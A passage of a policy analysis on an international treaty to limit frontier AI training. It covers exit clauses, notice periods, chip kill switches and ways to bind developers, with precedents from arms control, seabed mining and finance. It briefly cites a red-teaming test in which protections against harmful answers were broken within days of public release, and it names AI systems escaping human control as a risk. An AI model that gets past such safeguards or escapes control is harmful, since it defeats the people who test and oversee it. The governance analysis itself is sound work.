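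The Security Council did not sanction North Korea for the withdrawal itself. It imposed sanctions under Resolution 1718 in October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test, and later added much heavier ones. North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, cites the resolution as a precedent for action against a state that has already left, though Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions did not stop North Korea.

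The penalties also came too late. By then, North Korea had made plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods that inspectors had monitored until it expelled them. A penalty for leaving gives a state little reason to stay if it starts after the state has built the weapon. The notice period worked much better in 1993, when the other side had something to offer and North Korea had not yet tested a bomb.

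### How the United States left two missile treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal, saying that the treaty prevented the United States from protecting itself against terrorists and rogue states. The United States began building interceptor silos in Alaska days after the exit took effect in June 2002. Russia called the decision a mistake and abandoned START II, another arms treaty. But START II had never entered into force, and Russia had signed a new agreement on nuclear warheads with the United States three weeks earlier, so the United States lost very little by leaving.

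The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019. Russia denied the violation and kept the disputed missile. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles first, then dropped that promise in 2025.

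In the INF case, the notice period gave Russia a last chance to comply, but it also gave the United States time to prepare for the treaty's end. A pact between the United States and China would have the same weakness. Once either country gave notice, the other would start preparing too, and both could spend a twelve-month notice period getting ready to race.

A lawful exit seems to do little damage to a state's reputation. Schmidt studied treaties registered with the United Nations and found that after a state leaves one, the remaining members ratify 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. States outside the treaty do not react this way. A government that expected a decisive lead in AI would probably accept that loss.

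### Leaving the landmine ban

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997 requires six months' notice and a full explanation from any state that leaves. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025, and all five had left by late February 2026. They explained that Russia, which never joined the convention, had made their region much more dangerous by invading Ukraine.

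This resembles Finke's scenario for AI, in which an outsider's growing strength persuades members to leave. It also shows how exits can cluster, since the five states had the same dangerous neighbour and each exit made the next politically easier. Their allies imposed no sanctions, and it is hard to imagine them punishing friendly states for preparing to defend themselves. Members of an AI regime might be just as reluctant to punish an ally that left because it feared a hostile outsider.

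Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining the convention, so it could not take them out of storage when it left. A state that leaves may need time to replace what it destroyed or dismantled as a member, even if the law no longer restrains it.

Ukraine could not leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the state leaving is at war. In July 2025 it said that it was suspending the convention instead, although the text does not provide for suspension. Russia also suspended New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, and so avoided the three months' notice required for withdrawal. An AI treaty should treat an unauthorised suspension as a violation, because otherwise a state could stop complying immediately, without notice.

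### What notice periods achieve

| Agreement | Notice | Other conditions | States that have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events | North Korea (disputed) |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | Extraordinary events | United States |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | Extraordinary events | United States |
| Landmine ban | 6 months | Full explanation, no exit during a war | Five European states |
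| Paris Agreement | 12 months | No notice in the first three years | United States, twice |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | Extraordinary events, removal of chips | – |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Extraordinary events | – |

The Paris Agreement on climate change shows how a long exit delay can take up most of a government's term. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement's rules delayed the exit until November 2020. His successor rejoined almost immediately, so the United States was out for only 107 days (Huikuri 2023). When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year restriction on giving notice had expired, and the exit took effect after one year.

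However, the delay did much more to preserve membership than compliance. In 2017 the Trump administration said it would immediately stop carrying out the agreement, more than three years before it could legally leave. A notice period in an AI agreement would have little value unless inspectors kept their access and the limits on training remained enforceable until it ended.

### Four months or twelve

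Finke and the MIRI draft recommend different notice periods because they address concerns about different states. Finke imagines an outsider with enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the shortest planned time for a gigawatt site is twelve months. If members give four months' notice when construction begins, they will be free to respond by the time it ends. With twelve months' notice, the outsider could train models for eight months before members could legally do the same.

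Scher and colleagues worry more about the state that leaves, and use the twelve months to make sure it cannot build dangerous systems afterwards. Under the shorter period, a departing state that kept 100,000 chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run about five months after giving notice.

A four-month notice period is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of the agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. It is also only short enough if members notice the outsider's construction immediately. If they took two months to notice, they would be free of the agreement two months too late. Finke acknowledges that build times could get shorter, and that the reasoning changes if members can predict or prevent an outsider's expansion. A good chip register might warn them before construction began, and they could then accept a longer notice period.

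A treaty could use both periods. Twelve months could be the general rule, but a majority of members could vote to release everyone after four if they confirmed that an outsider was about to overtake them. That would protect members from the outsider without letting one state use a weak excuse to leave early. But the vote would have to be quick, and a member that was well ahead might exaggerate the threat to trigger it.

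If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. No party could leave that treaty before the end of 1936. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and in 1937 it began building the battleship Yamato, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. The fixed term bound the parties for a long time but did not change Japan's aims. In the exit-cost model, a treaty with no exit attracts only states that gain little outside it, so leaving out the clause would work best if the leading powers already considered the race worthless.

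### Agree on how the limits could end

Some states will want to leave because the limits no longer serve their purpose. Those states have less reason to go if members have agreed beforehand on when to relax the limits. Finke examined eight existing treaties or pairs of treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the whole agreement because it had achieved its purpose.

Finke proposes a five-year agreement with the compute limits in force from the start. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limits. These would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

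Good conditions are hard to write because they should depend on the actual danger, be easy to verify, leave governments some control and preferably have a successful precedent. Finke rates seven options, and none does well on every criterion. An expiry date is easy to verify but unrelated to safety. Companies could prepare for the date and start enormous training runs the next day. A rule that relaxed the limits after several years without serious AI incidents might reward luck, and anyone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident.

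Technical tests can also give false reassurance. In one case that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none found an input that worked on all ten test questions. After the test opened to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A regime that had relaxed its limits after the first result would have relied on protections that could be broken.

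Scher and colleagues suggest stricter conditions, including years of success in solving AI control problems, expert consensus that the methods work, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Their agreement has no expiry date, and members could change it only by consensus of the Executive Council. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the limits in place indefinitely, perhaps because they suited its own industry.

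If the leading powers deadlock, the limits continue under the MIRI draft but can lapse under Finke's proposal. Continuing them is safer if the danger remains, but worse for a state that no longer believes in the danger and is still bound by them. A compromise might keep the limits in place but let a large majority raise them in small steps. Joining would then be less frightening than under permanent limits with vetoes for the United States and China, though those two might refuse to give up their vetoes.

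### What a leaver should give back

Under the MIRI draft, a state would have to hand over or permanently disable every large cluster of AI chips on its territory, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment, before it could leave. Scher and colleagues say they did not readily find a requirement this strong in earlier withdrawal clauses. The requirement would prevent a state from starting a forbidden training run the day after it leaves, which a notice period alone cannot do.

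The clause would also be expensive for a country that left. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a country with a million of them would lose about $31 billion worth of chips, as well as the use of its data centres. The rule would apply even to chips the country owned before joining. A government with a large AI industry might see the clause as a reason not to join. If it did join and later wanted to leave, it could refuse to hand anything over.

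A narrower rule would require a departing state to return only what it got through membership. Nuclear suppliers have used this approach. American law requires most nuclear cooperation agreements to give the United States the right to demand the return of materials and equipment if the buyer tests a nuclear weapon or ends IAEA safeguards. For AI, the rule matters more for chipmaking machines than for chips, because the machines stay useful for longer. A state would keep the chips it had before joining, so it would lose less by leaving, but its exit would be less safe for everyone else.

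No rule can recover everything a departing state has received, because its engineers will remember what they learned and its government can keep hidden copies of model weights. The treaty should therefore exclude the most dangerous knowledge and weights from the benefits it offers members.

Who receives the hardware also matters. Under the MIRI draft, a state that leaves would give its hardware to a recipient approved by the Executive Council, which means one acceptable to the United States and China. In *Article XV*, the withdrawal clause of the parallel version on the If Anyone Builds It website, the treaty's agency would approve the recipient. A smaller state would probably find that easier to accept than giving its chips to a group chosen by two rival powers.

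### Duties that continue after an exit

A treaty can also keep some duties binding after a state leaves. Huikuri cites the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign energy investments and continues to cover existing ones for 20 years after a state's exit. Italy left at the start of 2016. An oil company brought a claim against it under the treaty the following year, and in 2022 arbitrators awarded the company about €190 million, although another panel annulled the award in 2025.

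Continuing duties had force in that case because a private company could bring a claim for money. An AI regime would need its own means of enforcement, such as deposits that a leaver forfeits or supplies that members can withhold. Suitable duties might be to continue allowing inspectors at sites that received chips through the regime, to protect secrets learned during inspections, and never to release model weights received as a member. These duties are less demanding than giving up all the leaver's chips, and they could end when the equipment becomes obsolete.

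The duty to accept inspections should be in a separate agreement that stays in force if a state leaves the regime. North Korea's full inspection agreement with the IAEA was tied to its membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so once it claimed to have left the treaty, it could also claim that inspectors had no right to return. A separate agreement would have removed that legal excuse, although North Korea could still have refused to admit inspectors.

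### Who holds the switch

Scher and colleagues mention three stronger barriers to withdrawal that they leave out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's AI clusters. Chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or members could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the regime.

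These measures would raise K without the leaver's cooperation. But members could also threaten to impose the same cost on a state that had no intention of leaving, perhaps during a dispute over trade or territory.

Fear of such coercion could easily outweigh the benefits of membership. If a state sees a 5% chance that someone will abuse the switch, and would lose 40 if that happened, the value of joining falls by 2. In the exit-cost model, joining is then worth at most 2.8, so a state that could get 3 by staying out would refuse to join even if it could leave without penalty.

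Spreading the keys among more countries helps only if no single country can block approval. Suppose a state is one of nine keyholders, and each of the other eight has a 2% yearly chance of unfairly refusing to renew the state's licence. If all nine must approve, the state has a 15% chance of losing its computers each year. If any five approvals are enough, at least five of the others would have to refuse, which is extremely unlikely if they decide independently. Allies do not, so each rival bloc would want enough keys to protect its members. The mutual switches proposed for the United States and China could not use a majority rule, since each country would hold the other's switch.

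The length of a licence involves a similar compromise. A state that left with 100,000 chips could complete three training runs of 10^26 FLOP before a 90-day licence expired. A two-week licence would expire before it finished one, but would give a wrongly accused state only two weeks to appeal. A better design would block large training runs when a licence expired but let existing models keep working. This would reduce both the power to coerce and the harm from mistakes, but engineers would first have to make chips that could reliably distinguish the two uses and resist tampering by a government.

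Putting data centres abroad needs no new chip technology, but it lets the host country coerce the owner. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. The freeze did not end the war, and it gave other governments a reason to keep valuable assets at home. Small states that already rent computing power abroad might accept the arrangement if several hosts guaranteed their supply. The United States and China would be much less likely to accept it for their own frontier data centres, which the regime would most need to control.

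## Bind the companies that build the models

Companies train nearly all frontier models, and a company can move its business abroad far more easily than a state can leave a treaty. A government could comply fully with the treaty and still lose its leading developer to a country outside it.

In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman argue that companies should sign AI agreements alongside states. Governments neither understand nor control AI, they argue, so a regime that excludes the developers will fail. In earlier waves of technology regulation, they say, governments left companies alone until they overstepped and then reacted harshly, which helped neither side. Companies would not get the same rights as states, and states would keep "final veto power" over policy.

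Bremmer and Suleyman concede that companies have no democratic mandate and may skew the rules in their own favour (regulatory capture). One World Trust replies that including technology companies in governance could give them undue influence, and asks for a detailed plan to keep the new bodies independent of both corporations and governments. It supports making developers prove their systems safe, but notes that this would raise entry barriers and so favour the largest companies. This makes capture hard to recognise, because a big developer might support a strict rule out of concern for safety or to keep out competitors.

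The veto would let states block a rule that companies wrote for themselves, but it would not stop a company from moving to avoid a rule it disliked.

Companies also cannot make treaties. The Vienna Convention covers only agreements between states, and in 1952 the International Court of Justice ruled that an oil concession between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was a contract, not a treaty. A developer's signature on an AI treaty would probably be only a political promise unless a national law or a contract gave it legal force.

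A signature also binds only the company that gives it. Inflection AI, which Suleyman ran when he co-wrote the essay, signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months after he and most of its staff had moved to Microsoft. Microsoft signed too, so they still worked for a signatory, but a company that had signed nothing could have hired them instead.

### Five legal routes

States have found several ways to give companies international duties, and each has a working example.

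| Route | Example | Who is liable | Who inspects | What a company loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National law required by a treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | The company, and the state if it fails to legislate | National and international inspectors | Its plants and customers in member states |
| Operating agreement alongside a treaty | Intelsat, Inmarsat | The company for its share of the costs, the state for the treaty | The organisation and its co-owners | Its stake in the venture |
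| Seat in the international body | International Labour Organization, International Telecommunication Union | The states that ratify | Supervisory committees, or nobody | Influence over future rules |
| Certified code | Private security companies | The company | Certifiers and an association | Customers who require certification |
| Contract with an international authority | Deep seabed mining | The company, and its sponsoring state if it supervised badly | The authority and the sponsor | Its rights to a site |

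The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to pass criminal laws that apply the treaty's bans to people and companies on its territory. International inspectors may visit a chemical plant, but its owner answers to national courts. No company had to sign anything, although the chemical industry advised the negotiators and helped test the inspection procedures. This arrangement avoids most objections about legitimacy because companies contribute expertise without making the law.

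The convention is weaker when companies move abroad. Members must extend their criminal law to their citizens' activities abroad, but this duty does not cover companies, so a subsidiary in a non-member state may not be bound. An AI treaty could close this gap by requiring members to regulate any developer that their companies or citizens control, wherever it operates.

Courts also have to get hold of the offender. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq chemicals for mustard gas in the 1980s and lived there from 1989 until the 2003 invasion. He then returned to the Netherlands, where a court convicted him of complicity in war crimes. Prosecutors reached him only after he had lost his refuge, and a delay like that would be much too long in the case of a dangerous AI model.

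Governments and companies together owned Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite communications network. Governments signed its treaty, and each government, or a telecommunications company it chose, signed a separate operating agreement. Comsat, a private company, signed for the United States. Signatories to the operating agreement paid for the satellites and had votes in proportion to their investment. Inmarsat, which served ships, had similar rules. A government was not liable for its company's debts to the organisation, but it had to stop the company from violating the government's treaty obligations.

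A signatory that left could get its capital back after settling its debts. Its government then had to appoint a replacement, take over the role itself, or leave as well, so a country's membership did not lapse just because its company had lost interest. This worked only while the organisations offered something companies could hardly get elsewhere. As private satellite networks grew, a stake became less valuable, and both organisations became private companies around 2000. The same design might suit a shared AI computing centre, but today's leading developers already have their own data centres, so a share in a joint one would not persuade them to accept a limit on training.

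### A seat or a certificate

In the International Labour Organization, each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, who vote separately. Employers therefore help decide the content of labour conventions, but the conventions bind only the states that ratify them. Employers can also obstruct enforcement. In 2012, in a dispute over the right to strike, the employers' group refused to agree on which countries' violations to discuss, and the committee responsible examined no individual cases that year.

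The International Telecommunication Union, which sets telephone and radio standards, lets companies join its technical work but leaves votes on treaties to states. A company can leave on six months' notice and go on selling phones. This arrangement works because companies want their equipment to be compatible with everyone else's. They gain no similar advantage from obeying a limit on training AI models.

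Giving companies even a non-voting seat can be contentious. In July 2026 the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-seabed mining, granted mining companies provisional observer status. Blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) quotes WWF, the conservation organisation, as objecting that this sent the wrong signal while the authority was investigating some of its contractors. AI developers would have information that treaty negotiators needed, so letting them speak without a vote seems reasonable, but the treaty would still need some other way to bind them.

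Private security companies accept a code of conduct instead. In 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad, where contractors had immunity from Iraqi law. Governments, companies and human rights groups later agreed on the code, and an association in Geneva has overseen it since 2013. Member companies obtain certification from independent auditors and accept monitoring by the association, which can suspend or expel them but cannot fine them.

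The code gets most of its force from customers. The US State Department has made membership a condition of some large contracts, and Swiss law requires companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland to sign the code. The Russian mercenary group Wagner never joined, since its main customers did not ask it to. Governments could likewise refuse to buy AI services from uncertified developers. That would matter much less to a company with hundreds of millions of private users than to one that depends on government contracts.

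### Contracts for the deep seabed

One World Trust mentions the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) as a possible model for an overarching AI convention. UNCLOS also goes further than most treaties in trying to bind companies directly. It treats the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of humankind and puts the Seabed Authority in charge of mining there. A company needs a contract with the authority and sponsorship from a member state. In return, it gets an exclusive right to explore a site and can sue the authority in a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

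In 2011 that chamber advised that a sponsor must take reasonable steps to keep its contractor within the rules, but is not automatically liable for the damage the contractor does. If the sponsor has taken those steps and the contractor cannot pay, the damage may go uncompensated. The chamber also said that poor states must supervise contractors as strictly as rich states must, because otherwise companies would look for sponsors "of convenience", as shipowners do with flags. A sponsor like Nauru (now Naoero), which has about 12,000 people, would find that standard hard to meet.

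Under the authority's standard contract, a company can give up its rights and leave without penalty, although it must still meet any obligations it has already incurred. It loses the site, which is a serious loss only if nobody else can offer it the same one.

### How a mining company used a non-party

Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian business, had exploration contracts with the Seabed Authority: NORI, sponsored by Nauru, and TOML, sponsored by Tonga. In March 2025 TMC announced that its American subsidiary would instead apply for permission to mine from the United States, which never joined UNCLOS.

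TMC had a commercial reason to be impatient. *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), from the German research institute RIFS, reports that the authority had worked on its mining rules since 2000, had still not authorised any commercial mining, and would continue negotiating into 2027. TMC said that NORI and TOML had together spent hundreds of millions of dollars. An AI regime that left developers waiting for decades would also push them to leave, however good its exit terms were.

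A 1980 American law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American citizens and companies to mine in international waters. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes it as an interim measure while states negotiated UNCLOS. President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits in April 2025, and NOAA published a faster procedure on 21 January 2026. TMC's American subsidiary applied under that procedure the next day and enlarged its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. The Canadian parent met the nationality requirement by using a subsidiary incorporated in the United States.

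Antsygina writes in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that the areas overlap substantially with those covered by NORI's and TOML's contracts. Delegates quoted in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) said that mining applications made outside UNCLOS also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the authority's planned mining enterprise. The authority's secretary-general has said that any unilateral mining violates international law.

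TMC never left the authority, since its subsidiaries kept their contracts while their sister company applied elsewhere. In July 2025 the authority began an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations, and in March 2026 it sent NORI questions. NORI and TOML sued in June. ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) reports that the judges in NORI's case did not grant its request to suspend the inquiry, but ordered the authority to follow due process and clarify its questions. Two days later the authority's council extended NORI's contract by five years, though many members insisted that the extension did not settle whether NORI had complied with its obligations.

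The authority was too slow to influence TMC's decision. Its council gave the responsible commission until the end of the second part of its next session, in 2027, to clarify the authority's questions. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that TMC expects NOAA to decide on the American application by mid-December 2026. TMC could therefore have an American permit months before the clarifications are due. At the speeds assumed earlier, an AI developer with 100,000 chips could complete more than 20 training runs of 10^26 FLOP between TMC's announcement in March 2025 and the end of 2026.

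The tribunal's order was still useful, because a company would be foolish to sign a contract under which it could be punished without learning why. Antsygina sees the lawsuit as both a genuine defence of contractors' rights and a source of leverage for TMC. An AI regime could act quickly and protect companies' rights if it could withhold new chips during an inquiry but had to give its reasons within days.

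TMC's escape is also incomplete. By November 2026 it had no American permit and had not begun commercial mining. Conservation groups had sued NOAA over an earlier stage of its application. UNCLOS bars its members from recognising rights to seabed minerals that a company acquires outside the system, so TMC might have trouble selling its metal in some countries. Allseas, which owns TMC's mining ship, is based in Switzerland, a member of the authority.

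### Writing a better contract

TMC benefited from the rule that each company in a group is a separate legal person. The authority has to connect NORI and TOML to their American sister company's actions, and the judges may have to decide whether TMC misused that separation. Negotiators had discussed requiring the parent company to provide a statement of liability, but had not agreed on it by March 2026. An AI regime should require the parent to sign for the whole group, and treat any affiliate's application to a non-party as a breach.

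It should also restrict what a departing company can take with it. Greenpeace told the authority's council that data NORI had gathered under its contract had informed the American application. An AI developer could similarly use test results and technical advice from the regime to build a model outside it.

A deposit would give the company something to lose immediately. Suppose a permit from a non-party would be worth $5 billion and the company has a 50% chance of getting it. If the company forfeits the deposit only when it gets the permit, the deposit has to exceed $5 billion to deter it from applying. If it forfeits the deposit as soon as it applies, anything over $2.5 billion is enough. The company would want the rules to define an application clearly before it paid the deposit.

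Even the best contract would not bind a company that hasn't signed it. Legal 500 names three other businesses that have applied for American exploration licences and reports that nine in total are in talks with the Trump administration.

### What AI companies promised in Seoul

No sponsor, contract or court backs the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025, setting out the thresholds at which they would consider risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

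METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, a fairly good record for a voluntary promise. The signatories included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as the West. But each company wrote its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing a model without timely safety information. Google denied this, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

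Anthropic gave a clearer example of how easily a company can exit a commitment. Since 2023, its safety policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Anthropic needed no regulator's approval for the change and faced no legal penalty.

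A company that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers without making the world much safer, just as a careful player in the minimum-effort experiments loses out while a careless one sets the result for everybody. That is a reasonable argument for binding all developers at once. But it also means a voluntary pledge is least reliable when rivals are close behind, which is when a regime would need it most.

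### The European Union's hold on developers

The EU's AI Act legally binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers from outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative inside it. The European Commission can fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, test a model and order its withdrawal. These powers were due to begin in August 2026.

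A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the large Chinese developers were not on the first list of signatories. A company that refuses the code can show compliance in another way, though it may face more questions, but it must still comply with the Act to keep selling its models in the EU.

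The strength of this hold depends on how much profit a company makes in Europe. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of $50 billion and a yearly profit of $10 billion, of which $2 billion comes from the EU. The largest possible fine is $1.5 billion, so the company would profit from a violation worth more than that even if it were certain to be fined, unless the Commission also withdrew the company's model from the market. A rule would drive the company out of Europe if it cost more than the $2 billion a year the company makes there.

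Companies have already held back products because of regulation. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. This kept the models from Europeans but made nobody safer, since people elsewhere could download the weights.

The Act also does less to control a model that a company never sells. A developer could train a dangerous model outside the EU, use it only for its own research, and largely avoid the Act. The Act exempts military models altogether. Finally, a developer's home government may take its side. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory towards American companies.

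### The White House accord

In September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems.

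The promise to monitor models during training improves on rules that apply mainly when a company sells a product. The incidents of July 2026 happened during tests, before any customer was involved. An outside auditor could also catch problems that a company's own staff had missed or chosen to ignore.

However, the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Nor does it require companies to report to regulators, according to *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin's commentary on plans for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. No federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents either. Lee and Hedlin propose that an industry body or a government agency choose and pay the auditors, so that auditors don't depend on the companies they judge.

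The US government has little capacity to check the results itself. Lee and Hedlin put the yearly budget of the main federal AI testing centre at $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. They also cite a count of 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from British developers. The American budget comes to about $250,000 per American model, although the British institute tests American models too.

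A company that abandoned the accord would mainly lose some reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill. Claiming audits that never took place could be risky under American law against deceptive business practices, but a company could avoid that by openly withdrawing its promise. The signatories acknowledge that the measures might later become law. Trump has also created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. It can recommend rules but is not a regulator.

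| Undertaking | Who is liable for a breach | Who checks | What a company loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Nobody, in law | Outsiders who read the company's publications | Reputation |
| A developer's own safety policy | Usually nobody, in law | Mostly the company | Reputation |
| EU code of practice | The company, through the AI Act | European Commission | An easier way to show compliance |
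| EU AI Act | The company | European Commission | The EU market |
| White House accord | Usually nobody, in law | The company and an outside auditor | Reputation and political goodwill |

### The route that is hardest to escape

Companies would find it hardest to escape the rules by relocating if a treaty required its members to pass national laws that applied wherever a company had chips, customers or controlling owners. A developer can set up a foreign subsidiary in a few days, as TMC's use of an American one suggests, but moving 100,000 chips and their power supply would take many months. Members could require a training licence for every large data centre on their territory, whoever owned it, and allow chip exports only to sites where similar rules applied.

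A shared market adds to this. The developer in the earlier example would leave the EU to avoid a rule that cost it $3 billion a year. If the members together accounted for 80% of its profit, leaving would cost it $8 billion, and it would stay. Members would have to apply the rule to companies that train dangerous models anywhere, because a ban only on selling those models would still let the developer keep them for itself.

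The other routes can fill particular gaps. A contract signed by the parent company could make a developer forfeit a deposit if any affiliate moved a forbidden project abroad, and it would let the developer challenge unfair treatment in court. Certification could supply trained auditors, as long as companies did not choose their own. Developers should also be able to comment on technical rules before states vote, since officials could easily write a limit that was impossible to measure.

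National law still depends on a government willing to enforce it, and governments like to protect their leading companies. International inspectors and the threat of losing chip supplies would give other members some protection against a government that ignored violations. Those members would have much less influence over an American developer if the United States stayed outside the treaty, as it has with UNCLOS.

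## Contain countries, firms and models outside the agreement

Some states will refuse even good terms, some companies will move to those states, and some chips and models will leak to unauthorized users. Members can control what their own banks, ports and chipmakers do and what enters their markets, even though their agreement cannot impose duties on an outside state. Governments have long used such controls against money laundering and unsafe ships.

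### Lists that work through private banks

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering and, later, terrorist financing. It has no founding treaty, and its standards bind banks only through national law. FATF evaluates countries and publishes two lists. The grey list names countries that have serious weaknesses but have promised to fix them by a deadline. The blacklist names the worst cases, which are Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

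Grey-listing puts pressure on a country by making banks more cautious, though it doesn't restrict any transactions. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that American banks need not apply stricter checks to every customer connected to a listed country. But a foreign bank that handles payments for a bank in a listed country expects more compliance work and more questions from its regulator, so it may lend less or end the relationship.

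Estimates of how much FATF gray-listing reduces capital inflows vary widely. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries and found an average reduction of 7.6% of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, put the fall at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with a yearly GDP of $100 billion, that is $325–650 million a quarter, compared with about $1.9 billion under the earlier estimate. The newer estimate is probably lower partly because Lagarda and Verastegui try to isolate the extra effect of the published listing, and banks and investors often react earlier, while FATF is still evaluating a country. Several older studies found little or no effect.

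An AI regime should not copy every feature of these lists. Lagarda and Verastegui find that only 40–70% of the lost inflows return after delisting, so a country is still worse off after it has complied. The losses are concentrated in emerging and developing economies, some of which may be unable to comply. FATF's president said that 84% of assessed outcomes in the least developed countries were rated as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A fall in inflows also shows that listing hurts a country, but does not show that it reduces money laundering.

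An AI regime could list countries that keep no chip register or ignore smuggling. Chip sellers, server makers and cloud companies would then take the place of the banks. They would probably act on the list only if their own governments punished them for supplying smugglers, since otherwise they would treat a listed country like any other customer. The list could put real pressure on a small haven that depends on imported chips, but would have little effect on a great power that makes its own.

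### A Security Council order to every state

The UN Security Council can bind states that have refused to sign a treaty, because every UN member has agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. It used this power in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to several countries. Resolution 1540 orders all states to deny support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also outlaw such activity, secure sensitive materials, and control their borders and exports. These duties apply to India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

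Nearly every state has sent at least one report to the committee that monitors the resolution's implementation, and many have passed new laws. But the committee cannot inspect or punish anyone, and many states still lack some of the required controls. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much trafficking the resolution has prevented.

A UN Security Council resolution on AI, modelled on Resolution 1540, could require every state to register large clusters and ban unlicensed frontier training. This approach would suit AI because most developers are private companies. However, Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one acting without a state's lawful authority, so under the same wording a haven could shelter a developer by licensing it. An AI resolution would therefore need to set minimum conditions for a valid licence. The United States or China could also veto it, so it could extend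 an agreement between them to other states but not replace one.

### How ports deal with lax flags

A shipowner can register a vessel in a country that rarely checks its safety, much as an AI developer might look for a lenient host. The ship still has to visit ports, and states can set conditions for entering theirs. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, requires its parties to give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than ships from parties. A country outside the treaty takes on no obligation, but its ships have to meet the treaty's standards to trade with members.

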